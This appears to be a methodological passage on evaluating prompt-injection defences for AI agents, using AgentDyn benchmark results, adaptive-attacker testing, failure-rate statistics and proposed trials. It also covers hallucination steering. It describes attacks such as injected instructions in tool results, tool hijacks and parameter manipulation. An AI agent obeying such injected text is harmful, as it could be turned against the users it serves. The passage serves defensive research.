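Injection defences can block helpful instructions, and benchmarks miss this side effect more often than any other. For example, a checkout page may display "Please log in first". This instruction doesn't come from the user, but the assistant has to follow it to finish the purchase. AgentDojo's clean data contains few such instructions, and only 6 of its 97 tasks require the assistant to change its plan along the way. A defence can therefore score well on AgentDojo by ignoring every instruction in the data it reads.

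*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks in shopping, software repositories and daily life, each with at least one helpful instruction that the assistant can't avoid. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. Combining the *AgentDyn* tasks with attackers' goals gives 560 security cases. The table shows part of the paper's comparison of ten defences. All rows use GPT-4o except the last two, which use Llama-3.3-70B and a version of it fine-tuned to resist injection.

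| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard2, a filter | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard, a filter | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT, which checks departures from a plan | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| None (Llama) | 10.0% | 11.9% |
| Meta SecAlign (Llama) | 55.0% | 9.0% |

Every defence that cut attack success below 2% also made the assistant much less useful. CaMeL, which separates planning from untrusted text, stopped every attack but completed no tasks. That result may understate CaMeL's usefulness. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of tests on the same benchmark because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each setting. The same paper classes only 18 of the 60 tasks as fully specified by the user, which puts any system that plans everything in advance at a disadvantage.

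Meta SecAlign has the best balance in the table, but it completed over five times as many tasks as the original Llama, so fine-tuning must have changed more than its resistance to injection. Small differences mean little here, and PromptGuard2's apparent improvement over no defence is only four tasks out of 60.

Steering has the same problem if it weakens every instruction in a tool result. This may be why CounterSteer reduced GLM-4.5-Air's usefulness by about a fifth on AgentDyn but did not reduce it on AgentDojo.

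### New topics, models and attacks

New questions from the same dataset are a weak test, as the shortcuts in injection probes showed. When Luo and colleagues repeated their experiment with a new set of factual claims, the preference score reliably improved in only one of three models, and the share of correct choices didn't reliably improve in any.

Yang and colleagues changed the language of the prompts from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In Gemma-2-2B, difference-in-means steering increased expression of the concept by 0.31 both before and after the change. But the loss in relevance to the user's request rose from 0.27 to 0.61, and the loss in fluency from 0.26 to 0.58, both on two-point scales. A researcher who measured only expression of the concept would have concluded that the method worked equally well in the new languages.

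Attack success rates can also differ between benchmarks. Meta SecAlign let through 1.9% of attacks on AgentDojo and 9.0% on AgentDyn, although both tests used the same style of attack.

### An attacker who adapts

AgentDyn's attacks all use one well-known template, which presents the injected text to the assistant as important. Li and colleagues focus on older models because they expect that developers have trained many newer ones on this template. A newer model could score well because it recognises the template, and its score would then be weak evidence of how it handles other attacks. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, the attacker rewrote failed attacks after seeing how the target model responded, but never saw the detectors' scores. A proper adaptive test would give the attacker the steering vector, its strength and any detector scores, and have the attacker design new attacks against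 each defence.

Even a perfect result is weak evidence if the sample is small. If each attack succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that all $n$ attacks fail is $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 300$, this is about 5%, so a defence that stops all 300 attacks in a test could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. As a rule of thumb, no success in $n$ attempts rules out rates above roughly $3/n$ at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts with no success.

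A 1% failure rate is a serious weakness against someone who can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

At 0.1% per attempt, it is still almost 10%.

Real attempts aren't independent, which can make these figures too high or too low. In the search over wordings against CounterSteer, about 30% of individual attempts at parameter manipulation succeeded. If the 24 attempts on each case had been independent, at least one would have succeeded on virtually every case, but all 24 failed on 5 of the 18 cases. However, an attacker who learns from failures can break more cases than independent attempts would. Researchers should therefore report the share of cases that the attacker breaks within a stated number of attempts, as well as the average success rate.

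### Different standards for the two failures

For hallucination, where nobody is trying to defeat the method, an average over realistic questions is a reasonable measure. But researchers should count answers corrected, spoiled and withheld separately. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, gets 300 wrong and declines 100. An edit then changes its answers as follows:

| Before the edit | Right after | Wrong after | Declined after |
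|---|---|---|---|
| Right (600) | 540 | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong (300) | 20 | 160 | 120 |
| Declined (100) | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The edit corrected 20 wrong answers, made 10 right ones wrong, and withheld 120 wrong answers and 50 right ones. Wrong answers fell from 300 to 170, but coverage also fell, from 90% to 73%. A fair comparison lowers the original model's coverage to 73% too, by withholding the answers it is least confident about. If that removes 110 wrong answers and 60 right ones, 190 wrong answers remain, 20 more than with the edit.

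A single score can also hide damage to answers that a system keeps. Huang compares two systems that revise drafts using the same retrieved evidence. On one set of questions, the first system raised the score for supported statements by 12.9 points but fully preserved the draft's intent in only 16% of cases, while the second raised the score by 8.0 points and preserved the intent in 90%.

An experiment on prompt injection must report how the defense performs in the worst case, because an attacker who finds one wording that works can send it to everyone who uses the same assistant. So a strong average across many types of attack doesn't make up for one type that usually works.

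### A trial for hallucination

A trial could use one open model in six arms:

- the unmodified model
- a prompt that tells it to decline when unsure
- fine-tuning on the examples used to fit the vector
- steering
- steering with the prompt
- steering along 20 random directions, with doses matched on unrelated prompts.

In a short preliminary test, the researchers would reverse the vector and check that false answers increase. They would use 1,000 development questions to set the prompt, layer and steering strength, and publish these settings before the main test.

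The main test would use 2,000 open questions, half on topics not used in development. In each arm, the software would withhold the least confident answers, leaving 1,600 (80% coverage). Graders would check answers against outside sources without knowing which arm produced them. The main measure would be the number of false answers, with separate counts of answers corrected, withheld or made wrong relative to the unmodified model. Each arm would also be tested on mathematics, following instructions and summarising supplied documents, with 1,500 items per test.

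Suppose the best rival method gives false answers to 20% of the questions and steering to 17%, and that exactly one of them gives a false answer on 15% of the questions. A trial of this size would detect the 3-point difference about 93% of the time.

Steering fails if the 95% interval for its advantage over the better of the prompt and fine-tuning includes zero. It also fails if steering along random directions works as well, if the advantage disappears on the new topics, or if the interval for any other test includes a loss of more than three points. If steering beats the alternatives only when combined with a prompt, it is useful as an addition to a prompt but not as a replacement. A second model from another family should give the same result before anyone generalises.

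### A trial for prompt injection

An experiment on prompt injection would compare no defence, spotlighting, fine-tuning, data-flow rules outside the model, steering, and steering combined with those rules. The reversed steering vector and random directions again belong in a preliminary test.

The researchers would write 300 different user tasks, each with its own attacker goal. AgentDyn's 560 cases come from 60 tasks and 28 goals, so they amount to far fewer than 560 independent tests. An adaptive attacker gets 100 attempts at each task, or up to 30,000 runs per arm, and a program checks whether the attacker achieved its goal. Tool hijacks and parameter manipulation need 300 tasks each, since a defence can stop one and miss the other. The attacker must also succeed on most tasks when there is no defence, because otherwise a low success rate against the defence might only mean the attacker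 is weak.

An experiment must measure usefulness on a separate set of 600 tasks with no attack, half of which require the model to follow an instruction from an outside source. If a defence changes the outcome of 10% of these tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the change in completion rate extends about 2.5 percentage points either way.

If the attacker breaks none of the 300 tasks, the researchers can say with 95% confidence that an attacker of this strength would break fewer than about 1% of similar tasks. One broken task raises that limit to about 1.6%, which is too high to support a claim of "below 1%". Steering also fails as an addition to the rules if it doesn't reduce the number of successful attacks, or if the confidence interval for usefulness includes a loss of more than five points in either half of the tasks. A developer who only wants to know whether the assistant can safely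 send money unattended can stop the trial at the first successful attack.
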